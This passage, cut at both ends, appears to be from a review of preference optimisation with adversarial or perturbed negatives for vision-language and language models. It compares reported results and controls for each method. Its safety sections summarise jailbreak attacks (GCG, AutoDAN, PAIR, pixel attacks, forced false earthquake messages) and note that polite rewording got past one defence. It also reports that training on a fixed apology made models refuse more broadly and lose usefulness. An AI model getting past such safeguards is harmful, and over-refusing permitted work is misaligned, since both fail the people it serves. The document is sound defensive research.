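| 10 | 4/255 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 40% | 57.5 |
| 20 | 2/255 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 39% | 59.4 |
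| 20 | 4/255 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 33% | 59.8 |
| 20 | 8/255 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 41% | 59.3 |

The shortest attack gave by far the lowest CHAIR$_S$, even lower than the full method. The setting used for the main results, 20 steps of 4/255, gave the highest of the five. All five settings did better than random noise on this measure, which is the paper's best evidence that its main finding did not come from chance in a single run.

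A weaker attack may work better because it produces mistakes closer to the model's ordinary ones, as the argument about unnatural errors would predict. But CHAIR$_S$ does not rise steadily with step size, and it fell again when the step size doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. The five results differ by up to 3.3 points, more than the 2.4-point gap between PGD and random noise on the same model, and some of this spread may be chance.

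Four of the five attacks raised the hallucination rate on MMHalBench by five to seven points, or about five to seven questions. The fifth, the main setting, lowered it by one point. So on Qwen2-VL, PGD negatives reduced invented objects in descriptions but did not reliably reduce hallucinations in answers to questions.

### Did the models rely less on the language prior?

Liu, Xiong and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their attacked images make models rely on the language prior. The first is the models' answers to those images. Random noise on a picture of historical landmarks produced vague answers about a castle or a tower. With the attacked version of the picture, Qwen2-VL named the Colosseum and the Pantheon, and Qwen2.5-VL named a church in a town in Ticino, Switzerland. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute both answers to the language prior.

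That is plausible for the Colosseum, an obvious guess for anyone asked about historical landmarks without a picture. It is less convincing for the church in Ticino, which few people would guess from the question alone. An attack that made the picture look like an Alpine lakeside town could equally have produced that answer. The examples show that the attacked models kept to the question and gave specific answers. Random noise did not have this effect here.

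The second kind of evidence is image information gain, which compares an answer's log-probability with the image and with a blank one. During training on PGD negatives, the gain rose for the chosen answers and stayed low for the rejected ones. The gain does not change if an answer's log-probability rises equally with and without the image, so the model did come to depend more on the image for the chosen answers. However, these were its training answers, and there is no matching curve for random negatives. Any method that favours image-dependent answers over others might produce the same rise, so the curve is weak evidence about the effect of targeting.

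### Random corruptions differ from one another

MBPO's control uses one kind of random corruption at one strength, though other experiments show that the choice matters a great deal. *IRIS* (2026), a preference method that trains in successive rounds, uses an altered image as the negative input, much as mDPO does. Its appendix compares four such images on LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of which involves a gradient. After two rounds, the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination was:

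| Negative image | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| A random other image | 21.6% |
| All black | 19.3% |
| Random crop | 15.7% |
| Gaussian noise, 500 diffusion steps | 11.3% |

The best random corruption had about half the hallucination rate of the worst. The differences were much smaller after the first round, when the rates ranged from 17.5 to 20.4 percent. MBPO uses its altered images only to obtain text, so the ranking may not apply to it. But the untargeted methods differed by ten points, so it is risky to use a single noise setting to represent them all.

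*MCM-DPO* (2025) tests five kinds of rejected image for writing alt-text, the short descriptions that screen readers read aloud. It concludes that rejected images generally work better when they resemble the original. Noise gave the best results, scoring 208.0 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human-written descriptions, compared with 205.2 for cropping and 200.4 for a black image. However, the black image, which looks nothing like the original, did slightly better than cropping on the three other text measures. Noise worked best at 700 diffusion steps, compared with the 500 used in *IRIS*, so the right amount probably depends on the task.

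Masking needs similar care. *HII-DPO*, which masks an object that the scene would lead a model to expect, found that masking in repeated passes consistently worked better than masking once. It also found that a lower threshold for its object detector led to wrong labels in the preference pairs, which could worsen hallucination. Repeated masking and a higher threshold both help make the negative examples accurate, and neither uses an attack gradient.

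### Gradient and Gaussian negatives in pretraining

A comparison that includes both gradient-guided and Gaussian negatives comes from outside preference learning. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, study the training of CLIP, which learns to place the vector of an image near that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The other captions are the negatives. To get harder ones, they alter the vector $t$ of a wrong caption that already lies close to the image's vector $v$:

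$$t + \eta_0, \quad \eta_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I) \qquad\qquad t + \delta\,\nabla_t (v^\top t) \qquad\qquad t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_t (v^\top t)\big)$$

The first adds Gaussian noise, the second follows the gradient of the similarity $v^\top t$ between image and caption, and the third uses only the signs of that gradient. Because the gradient with respect to $t$ is $v$, the gradient-guided negative is the wrong caption's vector with a small amount of the image's vector added.

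The three changes differ in size, even though all three coefficients are 0.01. The vectors have length 1 and 512 entries, so the gradient step has length 0.01, while the sign step and the typical Gaussian noise both have length about 0.23. Only the sign step can therefore be fairly compared with the noise. If the entries of $v$ roughly followed a normal distribution, the sign step would raise the similarity by about 0.18 before the vectors are rescaled to length 1, while the noise would typically change it by 0.01 in either direction. The sign step therefore produces a much harder negative than noise of the same size.

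Harder negatives did not give better results. Among the pairs of strategies Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested, combining Gaussian noise with mixtures of two wrong captions gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. This combination reached 11.0 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for Gaussian noise alone and 10.1 percent for the same training without synthetic negatives. The figures are low because the models are small and were trained on about 1.7 million image-caption pairs.

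Giakoumoglou and colleagues warn that negatives containing some of the correct match push the model away from what it should learn. Their warning concerns strategies that mix in the correct caption or a large part of the image's vector. It may also apply to the gradient steps, which they do not test separately from the other strategies. Changing a caption's vector also does not produce a new response, whereas attacking an image in MBPO does. At most, the experiment suggests that harder negatives are not necessarily more useful.

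### Choosing words without an attack gradient

Targeting does not require an attack. *TARS* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the question rather than the image, changing the words least related to the image. Its preference pairs already include both responses, so, as in Adversary-aware DPO, the perturbation creates no new rejected text.

For each token $q_i$ of the question, CLIP computes the similarity between the token's vector and the image's. Let $P_i$ be the negative of this similarity, so that the least relevant token has the highest $P_i$. The method changes the $N_t$ tokens with the highest values, where

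$$N_t = \left\lfloor \frac{\omega}{\Delta P} \right\rfloor + 1$$

$\Delta P$ is the gap between the two highest values, $\omega$ sets the strength, and the brackets round down. With $\omega = 0.001$, the method changes three tokens when the gap is 0.0004 and one when it is 0.01. The main text gives $\omega$ as 0.1, which would mean changing 251 tokens at the smaller gap, but the best results in the appendix came from 0.001. The rule is a little odd, since a near tie between the two least relevant tokens is no reason to think that many others are irrelevant too.

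One version of the method masks the selected tokens, and another replaces them with other tokens, which the paper describes as synonyms in one place and as random vocabulary entries in another. The model then trains with DPO on the altered question. An extra loss compares the model's internal vectors for the altered and original questions after a Fourier transform, which separates slow changes along the text from fast ones. Zhang, Tao and colleagues intend this loss to preserve the overall meaning while tolerating changes to single words.

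TARS presents its method as a form of adversarial training, but it doesn't search for the worst perturbation. It chooses which tokens to perturb using fixed CLIP scores, not the loss of the model being trained, so it uses no attack gradient.

Their appendix compares several ways of choosing the tokens. All rows use LLaVA-1.5-7B, and every trained model uses preference data:

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Cog | MMHalBench hallucination rate |
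|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.7% | 4.2 | 61% |
| DPO, question unchanged | 26.4% | 56.6% | 2.5 | 61% |
| Most relevant tokens changed | 31.6% | 55.2% | 3.8 | 66% |
| Random tokens changed | 28.7% | 57.8% | 3.1 | 64% |
| Least relevant tokens changed (TARS) | 13.2% | 59.6% | 0.4 | 45% |

TARS halved the hallucination rate of ordinary DPO and also raised coverage, so the model did not improve by mentioning less. The paper describes comparing TARS with both random and uniform selection, but its "random" method samples tokens uniformly, so it tests only one untargeted method. Compared with DPO, random perturbation improved coverage and the MMHalBench score but worsened Cog and both hallucination rates in the table, though the text describes it as a modest improvement.

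Another experiment in the same paper suggests that targeting has a much smaller effect. When Zhang, Tao and colleagues removed the relevance scores from the method, the AMBER hallucination rate rose only to 17.7 percent. Without these scores, the method presumably perturbs random tokens, yet the appendix reports a rate of 28.7 percent for random tokens. The Fourier loss cannot explain the difference, because removing it as well gave a rate of only 18.5 percent. Targeting therefore lowers the rate by 15.5 points in one comparison and 4.5 in the other. In the first, perturbing random tokens is worse than leaving the question unchanged, while in the second, random perturbation accounts for most of the gain over DPO.

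Even the larger figure would not support the argument for PGD, because TARS changes only the words that matter least and so protects the information that supports the correct answer, whereas MBPO's attack destroys it. When Zhang, Tao and colleagues changed the most relevant words instead, which is closer to what an attack does, the model hallucinated more than after ordinary DPO. One would expect this of a method that keeps the same preferred response, because the altered question must still support that response. In TARS, as with the noisy diagrams in *NoisyRollout*, the perturbation works as augmentation.

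The fall in Cog from 2.5 to 0.4 suggests that the model invents fewer objects that one would expect to find in a scene. Zhang, Tao and colleagues also tracked the loss on held-out examples over 20 epochs. Ordinary DPO had the lowest training loss but the highest loss on questions with altered tokens. TARS had the lowest loss on both clean and altered questions, and random perturbation gave unstable results in between. However, the altered questions resemble the ones TARS trains on, so the test on those questions favours TARS.

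Adding data without targeting achieved much of the same improvement. Zhang, Tao and colleagues had a language model write five new preferred responses for each of their 4,800 examples, and DPO on the enlarged set lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 26.4 to 16.0 percent. Combining this augmentation with TARS gave 12.3 percent, only 0.9 points below TARS alone, so the two methods probably correct many of the same errors, although Zhang, Tao and colleagues argue that they correct different kinds.

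## Does training on adversarial negatives make models robust to altered images?

AdPO and Adversary-aware DPO make models much better at answering correctly, or refusing a harmful request, after an attacker has altered the image. Under attack, AdPO raised the caption score of a LLaVA model from 4.0 to 62.7, compared with 53.6 for an earlier method, and it hardly lowered the score on clean images. The dispreferred responses may have contributed little, because much of the robustness seems to come from training the model to give the right answer when it sees the altered image.

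### AdPO's encoder in larger models

Liu, Gui and colleagues trained the CLIP image encoder inside their small model for two epochs on ImageNet photographs, with 10-step PGD attacks. They then moved it into LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B, which use the same encoder but have language models that were not used in the training.

For each test, they attacked 500 randomly chosen images with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each attack took 100 steps, using gradients through the whole model to push its output away from a human-written caption or answer. They repeated this for up to five such texts per image. The training attack used only the encoder, so the test attack was different and stronger.

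The main earlier methods also train CLIP's encoder on attacked images, but without preference pairs. TeCoA trains the encoder to match an attacked image's vector to the text of the correct label. FARE uses no labels and keeps the features of an attacked image close to those the original encoder produces for the clean image. TGA-ZSR uses labels and adds text-guided attention.

These are the results for LLaVA with encoders trained at a budget of 2/255. The COCO columns give CIDEr scores for captions, which can exceed 100, and the VQAv2 columns give the percentage of image questions the model answered correctly.

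| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| TGA-ZSR | 108.5 | 55.6 | 31.1 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 23.1 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| AdPO, April 2025 | 114.3 | 62.7 | 40.7 | 71.9 | 34.1 | 23.1 |
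| AdPO, ICLR 2026 | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

In the April 2025 version, AdPO did clearly better on COCO captions. It lost 1.2 points on clean images, compared with 5.6 for FARE and 17.1 for TeCoA, and under attack it beat FARE by about nine points at both perturbation budgets. On VQAv2, AdPO showed no gain under attack. It scored 34.1 at 2/255, slightly below FARE and TGA-ZSR, but the three are indistinguishable because the standard error with 500 images is about two points. AdPO beat FARE by 0.6 to 2.9 points on Flickr30k captions and on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images.

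With OpenFlamingo, AdPO did outperform FARE on VQAv2, scoring 28.1 versus 24.0 at 2/255. On COCO it scored 38.2 versus 34.2. OpenFlamingo differs more than LLaVA from the small model used in training, so these results are good evidence that the encoder's robustness carries over to other language models.

The version published at ICLR 2026 reports much larger gains. AdPO's VQAv2 score at 2/255 rises from 34.1 to 52.3, while the scores for TeCoA, TGA-ZSR and FARE are unchanged. The only stated change to the training settings is a new weighting factor in the AIO term, and it isn't obvious why that would add 18 points. The ablations in the main text vary the preference loss, the type of attack and $\lambda$, but not this factor. Until someone isolates its effect or replicates the result, the April figures are a more cautious basis for comparison.

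### Clean performance against attacked performance

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and training with a larger perturbation budget usually lowers it more. In the April version, Liu, Gui and colleagues also trained encoders at 4/255. On LLaVA, the larger budget raised AdPO's COCO score under a 4/255 attack from 40.7 to 47.8 but lowered its clean score from 114.3 to 109.2. FARE's clean score fell further, from 109.9 to 102.4. The largest gain was on VQAv2, where AdPO's score under a 2/255 attack rose from 34.1 to 41.1, but TeCoA reached 41.0 with the same training perturbation budget.

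On OpenFlamingo, AdPO's scores on attacked images fell with the larger budget on all four datasets and at both attack sizes, and its clean scores fell too. The paper describes the encoder trained at 4/255 as more robust, which is true on LLaVA for captions and VQAv2 but not on OpenFlamingo.

AdPO's encoder did not make the model hallucinate less on clean images. Liu, Gui and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is present. The model scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 83.7 with AdPO's, 80.8 with FARE's and 75.9 with TeCoA's. This fits AdPO's design, which leaves the language model and its tendency to guess unchanged.

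They also ran targeted attacks, which try to make LLaVA output a given sentence, such as one saying that an earthquake is about to happen. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps at 4/255, with five sentences and 20 images per sentence. All 100 attacks succeeded with the original encoder, three with FARE and none with AdPO. TeCoA's counts add up to six, although the paper gives its average as 4 percent. The difference between FARE and AdPO could easily be chance. When Liu, Gui and colleagues trained the encoders at 4/255, no attack succeeded against any of the four methods, so preventing forced sentences does not require preference learning.

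### What the two terms of AdPO's loss contribute

In the April version, Liu, Gui and colleagues say that the preference term (PIO) can preserve performance on clean images but does not significantly improve robustness. They added the AIO term to improve robustness by training the model to produce the clean description when given the altered image.

That version contradicts itself about $\lambda$, the weight of the AIO term. According to its description of the method, a larger $\lambda$ improves performance under attack and a smaller one improves clean performance, but its account of the experiments gives the reverse. The ICLR version resolves this with a test on Flickr30k, in which clean performance hardly depends on $\lambda$ and performance under attack improves as $\lambda$ rises, with the best result at about 1. One would expect this from the loss, since $\lambda$ multiplies the term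 that rewards correct answers to altered images.

The preference term may contribute more to robustness than the April version suggests. In the ICLR version's graph, $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1.5 and the scores under attack lie roughly between 32 and 40, whereas FARE scored 29.5 on the same dataset at 2/255. If the lowest scores in that range come from $\lambda$ near zero, the preference term alone already gives more robustness than FARE, and the AIO term adds several points to a model that is already fairly robust.

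The gain over FARE can't be attributed to the rejected descriptions. Unlike FARE, AdPO trains with a language model attached, uses clean images as well as altered ones, and learns from full descriptions. Liu, Gui and colleagues credit the use of both clean and altered images. Isolating the effect of the rejected descriptions would require a run that drops them and keeps the clean description as the training target for both images. The April version has no such run, and neither do the ablations in the main text of the ICLR version.

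The choice of preference loss also seems to matter little. In the April version, training with IPO, KTO or StepDPO instead of DPO gave attacked VQAv2 scores between 32.0 and 32.6, compared with 32.4 for DPO. SimPO gave 30.7, possibly because it has no reference model, but with 500 images this gap could be due to chance.

### Keeping refusals intact under attack

Adversary-aware DPO tests a narrower kind of robustness, whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests. The version published in November 2025 covers five models of seven or eight billion parameters. Weng and colleagues used two attacks that optimise pixels. VisualAdv finds one perturbation for all requests, and MMPGDBlank finds a separate image for each. Both use 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that also supplied the training data. The attack success rate is the share of responses that a classifier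 judges harmful.

The method has two parts, an adversarially trained reference model and a DPO loss computed on attacked images. Weng and colleagues tested each part alone, along with simpler kinds of training. These are the success rates of MMPGDBlank, where half a percentage point is one request:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2-VL | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 84.0% | 48.5% | 30.0% | 65.5% |
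| Supervised, safe responses only | 76.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial reference model only | 1.0% | 8.5% | 4.0% | 22.0% |
| Adversarial loss only | 8.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| Both parts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 9.0% |

The full method gave the lowest rate on every model. On Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered the rate from 31.5 to 1.0 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for ordinary DPO. The table omits Qwen2.5-VL because the paper reports no separate test of the two parts on that model. Against VisualAdv on LLaVA-1.5, however, the adversarial reference model alone did better than the full method, allowing 2.5 percent of attacks to succeed compared with 5.0 percent.

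The table also suggests that dispreferred responses can improve resistance to attacks even when they come from a dataset and training uses only clean images. Supervised training uses only the safe responses, while ordinary DPO adds the harmful ones as negatives, and neither uses altered images. DPO did better on all four models, by 43 points on LLaVA-1.5. Part of this difference may come from longer training, since DPO ran for ten epochs and supervised training for two.

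Comparing ordinary DPO with the adversarial loss alone shows the effect of attacking the images most clearly, since both use the same pairs, $\beta$ and number of epochs. Training on the altered images cut the attack success rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent on LLaVA-1.5 and from 33.5 to 19.0 percent on InternVL2. On the other two models, DPO had already stopped most attacks, and the altered images reduced the number of successful requests by only seven and three.

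When only the adversarial reference model is used, the DPO stage trains on clean images alone. The attacked images are used earlier, to train the reference model to give the safe response, and the harmful response is used only to guide the attack. On LLaVA-1.5, this removed nearly all successful attacks, more than the adversarial loss did. On LLaVA-1.6, it did no better than ordinary DPO against MMPGDBlank. On the other two models, the adversarial reference model and the adversarial loss were about equally effective. As with AdPO, much of the robustness can come from training the model to give the right answer on altered images, but here comparing safe and harmful responses on attacked images adds some more.

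The attack may help by keeping the negatives hard. The harmful responses are fixed, and they become very improbable on clean images once the model has learned to refuse. The attack makes them probable again. In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that trivially wrong negatives destabilise preference training because they keep producing large, misdirected gradients even when their loss is negligible. In DPO, a pair with a loss of 0.01 also has a gradient weight of about 0.01, so its gradient can be large only if the gradients of the two responses differ greatly. Their argument concerns easy negatives in general, not attacked images, but if it is right, an attack that keeps negatives from becoming easy would also help stabilise training.

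The form of the loss matters more here than it did in AdPO. Weng and colleagues also tried adversarial training that minimises the log-probability of the harmful response minus that of the safe one, on the attacked image. Attacks still succeeded 17.5 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 9.5 percent on Qwen2-VL and 34.5 percent on InternVL2, about twice the rates with the adversarial DPO loss. This simpler loss has no lower limit, because the harmful response can always become less probable. They report that training became unstable and attribute this to the model making its outputs uniformly improbable. The comparison is uneven because they trained this baseline for only two epochs.

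### The cost of safer refusals

Safety training reduced scores on ordinary tasks. On MM-Vet, the full method lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 29.9 to 24.2 and Qwen2-VL's from 64.7 to 53.9. With standard DPO, they scored 28.9 and 63.6. Scores also fell on LLaVABench, which tests conversation, description and reasoning, but hardly changed on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark.

In these runs the safe response was always the same short apology, so a model could reduce its loss by refusing all kinds of requests more often. Weng and colleagues replaced the apology with longer responses from GPT-4o that explain why a request is unsafe. This restored most of the lost performance, with MM-Vet scores of 29.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 62.5 for Qwen2-VL. The MMPGDBlank attack succeeded 0.5 and 2.5 percent of the time, respectively, nearly as low as before. On InternVL2, the attack success rate fell from 9.0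 to 7.0 percent, and the MM-Vet score rose from 55.0 to 58.0.

The wording of the preferred response, not the perturbation, therefore caused most of the loss in usefulness. AdPO avoids this problem because its preferred response is the model's own description of the clean image, which already suits ordinary use.

Other defences involve the same trade-off. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations to move it away from harmful output, can make the model worse at interpreting images. To address this, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, combine steering with a second stage of preference optimisation.

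### The missing random-noise control

Weng and colleagues do not test random noise in place of the attack, and neither do the April version of AdPO or the main experiments of the ICLR version. All the earlier encoders in the AdPO comparison were also trained on gradient-guided attacks, and FARE's perturbation has the same aim as AdPO's. The results therefore support training on attacked images, but they do not show how much of the benefit depends on following the gradient.

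Noise would probably do worse here. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, training with noise gave almost no protection against attacks of the same size. Noise limited to 2/255 would barely change the encoder's features, so many of AdPO's rejected descriptions would probably be correct. Stronger noise would produce wrong descriptions, but it would train the model to handle visibly noisy photographs rather than small adversarial changes.

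This expectation is about which images a model should train on. We can infer little from it about which rejected texts are most useful, which is what matters for a method like MBPO.

Weng and colleagues tested how much the quality of the training attack matters, although all the attacks they compared use gradients. They trained with the adversarial loss alone and replaced PGD with one-step FGSM. With FGSM training, the MMPGDBlank attack succeeded 4.0 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 8.5 percent after PGD training, but 26.0 percent of the time on InternVL2, compared with 19.0 percent. It also succeeded on five more requests on LLaVA-1.6 and two more on Qwen2-VL when FGSM replaced PGD. A single gradient step gave all of PGD's gain over ordinary DPO on one model and about half of it on another, and MM-Vet scores were the same or higher with FGSM. The FGSM-trained models also stayed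 resistant to an iterative attack and showed no sign of the catastrophic overfitting that one-step training can cause.

Perturbing the language model's internal activations worked much less well than perturbing the image's pixels, although both methods follow the gradient. With the adversarial loss alone, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 31.5 percent, almost the same as the 33.0 percent under ordinary DPO, and on LLaVA-1.6 the rate rose from 7.0 to 12.0 percent. Weng and colleagues suggest that pixel changes work better because they are closer to what real attackers do.

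A control run using images with random noise would have taken little longer than the ordinary DPO run that Weng and colleagues had already done. On LLaVA-1.5, they measured 227 seconds per training iteration for the full method and 45 seconds for ordinary DPO. Most of the difference comes from the search for the perturbation, which random noise doesn't need.

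## Does the method carry over to text?

When developers have applied perturbations to text, they have mainly used them to alter the input inside the loss. Their methods perturb the prompt and keep both responses fixed, so the attack makes an existing negative example harder instead of creating a new one. On harmful requests, this has made some small models far more resistant to attack. It is less clear whether the gradient matters, because the main experiments do not compare the attack with random noise of the same size.

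A developer could also perturb the prompt's embeddings, sample an answer and reject it, much as MBPO does with images. B-APO already does this with the question that accompanies an image. Perturbing an image leaves the question intact, so the model answers the right question badly. In text-only tasks, however, the prompt often contains both the question and the evidence, so perturbing it may change the question. A good answer to the changed question is an easy negative for the original one. This may be why text methods start from existing responses. The problem would be smaller when the prompt contains a document and a question about it, since the developer could perturb only the document.

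### What a gradient can do with tokens

Because no token can change by a small amount, a gradient can help in only two ways. It can move the vectors behind the tokens, either the embeddings or the hidden states, which later layers compute from them. Or it can suggest which token to swap for which. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss $J$ by about

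$$(e_v - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} J$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. But the estimate is reliable only for small steps, and swapping a token can move the embedding a long way. Suppose each embedding were a single number $e$, the loss were $2e - 3e^2$, and the current token sat at 0, where the gradient is 2. For a replacement at 0.3, the estimated change in loss is +0.6 and the true change is +0.33. For one at 0.9, the estimate is +1.8 and the true change is −0.63. The replacement at 0.9 therefore has the higher estimate, although it lowers the loss.

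Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt, uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, which it then tries. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, took five backward passes and 2,565 forward passes for each update of an attack, or 513 forward passes for each backward pass. Researchers reported in 2026 that using gradients to search for token changes worked little better than choosing at random.

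Perturbing the embeddings avoids this search. The attack used by Xhonneux and colleagues takes ten forward and ten backward passes per example. One training step took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, whose batches were four times as large. But no one could type the perturbed prompt, so resistance to it might not extend to attacks made of real words.

### Attacking the prompt's embeddings

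Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO). Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $y_l$ and a safe response $y_w$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack moves the embedding of every token in the request, within a small distance, to make the harmful response more probable. For Gemma-2B, a model of two billion parameters, that distance is a tenth of the average size of an embedding. The loss is

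$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $x+\delta$ is the request with perturbed embeddings. As in Adversary-aware DPO, which came later, only the model being trained receives the perturbed input. The squared form comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that gives the difference between the log-ratios a target instead of rewarding ever larger values. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is 2.

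The earlier Adversary-aware DPO example shows how this changes the effect of an attack. The reference model gave the safe and harmful responses log-probabilities of −30 and −50 on the clean input, and the attack changed those of the trained model to −34 and −40. So $\Delta$ is $-4 - 10 = -14$, and the loss is 256. On the clean input, $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 4. The slope of the loss is −32 under attack and −4 on the clean input, so the attack makes this pair count eight times as much. With DPO and the same $\beta$, the pair's weight would rise only from 0.50 to 0.97. IPO therefore responds much more strongly to a successful attack, and it stops increasing $\Delta$ once it reaches 2.

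Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench with three attacks that use real text. Two of these are AutoDAN, which evolves deceptive prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, which has another language model revise the prompt after each failure. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, each model's score on MT-Bench (a ten-point test of general conversation), and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

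| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, before | 70.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, before | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |

Resistance to perturbed embeddings extended to typed attacks, but the models lost some general ability, especially Gemma. The attack during training was essential. After training with the same loss but no attack, GCG succeeded on one fewer request with Gemma and one more with Phi-3-Mini than before training. In Weng and colleagues' experiments with images, by contrast, ordinary DPO on clean pairs already stopped many attacks. IPO's target may explain part of the difference. On a clean prompt, the safe response's probability relative to the harmful one only has to rise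 about 7.4-fold, and a model could achieve that without changing how it behaves under attack.

The experiment shows that the attack matters, but not that it has to be accurate. When the attack took one gradient step instead of ten, GCG's success rate on Gemma fell by 62.5 points rather than 52.5, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.5 points rather than 1.4. Random noise might still do much worse, but Xhonneux and colleagues did not test it. Gemma-2B's embeddings have 2,048 entries, so for a 20-token prompt whose tokens matter equally, a step along the gradient would change the loss about 200 times as much as typical noise of the same magnitude.

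Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the embedding attack, which needs less compute, can stand in for GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only about four models, all versions of Gemma. Rewording a harmful request can also get past the training. When they phrased the requests politely, Gemma's compliance rate rose from 5 percent before CAPO to 10 percent after, while Phi-3-Mini's fell from 25 percent to zero. A polite rewording may lie far outside the small region around the original request that the attack searches.

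### Giving the reference model the same perturbed prompt

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, perturb embeddings for a different purpose. They want a model to keep ranking responses correctly when its users differ from the people and prompts in the training data. Their method has three parts: an attack on the prompt, extra weight for the groups of examples with the highest loss, and a penalty on large margins. The attack solves

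$$\max_{\delta}\; \Big\{\ell(h+\delta,\, y_w,\, y_l) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big\}$$

where $h$ is the prompt's embedding, $\ell$ is the preference loss with the margin penalty, and $\gamma$ sets the cost of a larger perturbation. The search starts at $\delta = 0$, takes several steps along the gradient and keeps the result within a fixed distance.

In Jian and Yang's loss, every term uses the perturbed embedding, for both the chosen and rejected responses and both the trained and reference models, so the $Z$ terms of the DPO derivation cancel exactly. But if training begins from a copy of the reference model, the margin is initially zero for every $\delta$, and the attack has no gradient to follow until training has made the two models different. In the example above, the reference model would also give log-probabilities of −34 and −40 on the perturbed prompt, and $\Delta$ would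 be 0 instead of −14.

CAPO's attack thus finds prompts on which the harmful response is probable, while TPO's finds prompts on which the preferences learned so far fail to hold. The first seems better suited to safety, where the absolute probability of a harmful response matters. Xhonneux and colleagues tried giving the perturbed prompt to the reference model as well, but this made DPO training unstable. They suggest that the reference model's probabilities on the clean prompt are roughly the right ones for the safe answer. Jian and Yang's attack and task are different, so their results do not contradict this.

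The margin penalty is another complication because it adds $\rho M$ to the DPO loss when the margin $M$ is positive. The loss then has a minimum at $M = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is about 4.6 for $\rho = 0.01$. Beyond that point the loss rises with the margin, so an attack that increases the loss would widen the margin further and make the negative easier.

Jian and Yang trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on preferences built from a dataset of emotional messages. They then replaced words in the test prompts with synonyms and measured how often the model ranked the preferred response first, both overall and in the worst of six groups of examples. WDPO, an earlier method, guards against changes in the whole distribution of preferences.

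| Training | Reworded prompts, average | Reworded prompts, worst group | Ordinary prompts, average | Ordinary prompts, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2% | 77.0% | 86.9% | 77.8% |
| TPO, margin penalty only | 84.3% | 79.8% | 85.6% | 78.3% |
| TPO, attack only | 84.7% | 81.1% | 85.9% | 83.8% |
| WDPO | 85.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| TPO, all three parts | 85.5% | 82.6% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

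The attack alone raised the average on reworded prompts by 1.5 points, and the margin penalty alone, which perturbs nothing, raised it by 1.1. The attack helped the worst group more, but that gain was larger on ordinary prompts than on reworded ones. The attack therefore seems to protect against overfitting in general more than against rewording specifically. Random noise can also protect against overfitting, though Miyato and colleagues found it much less effective than gradient-based perturbations in their text classifier. None of the variants in this comparison replaces the attack with noise.

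### Letting another model rewrite the prompt

An attack can also produce real text if a second language model writes it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, train an attacker model that writes eight variations $x'$ of each prompt. Their method, APL, gives each variation the score

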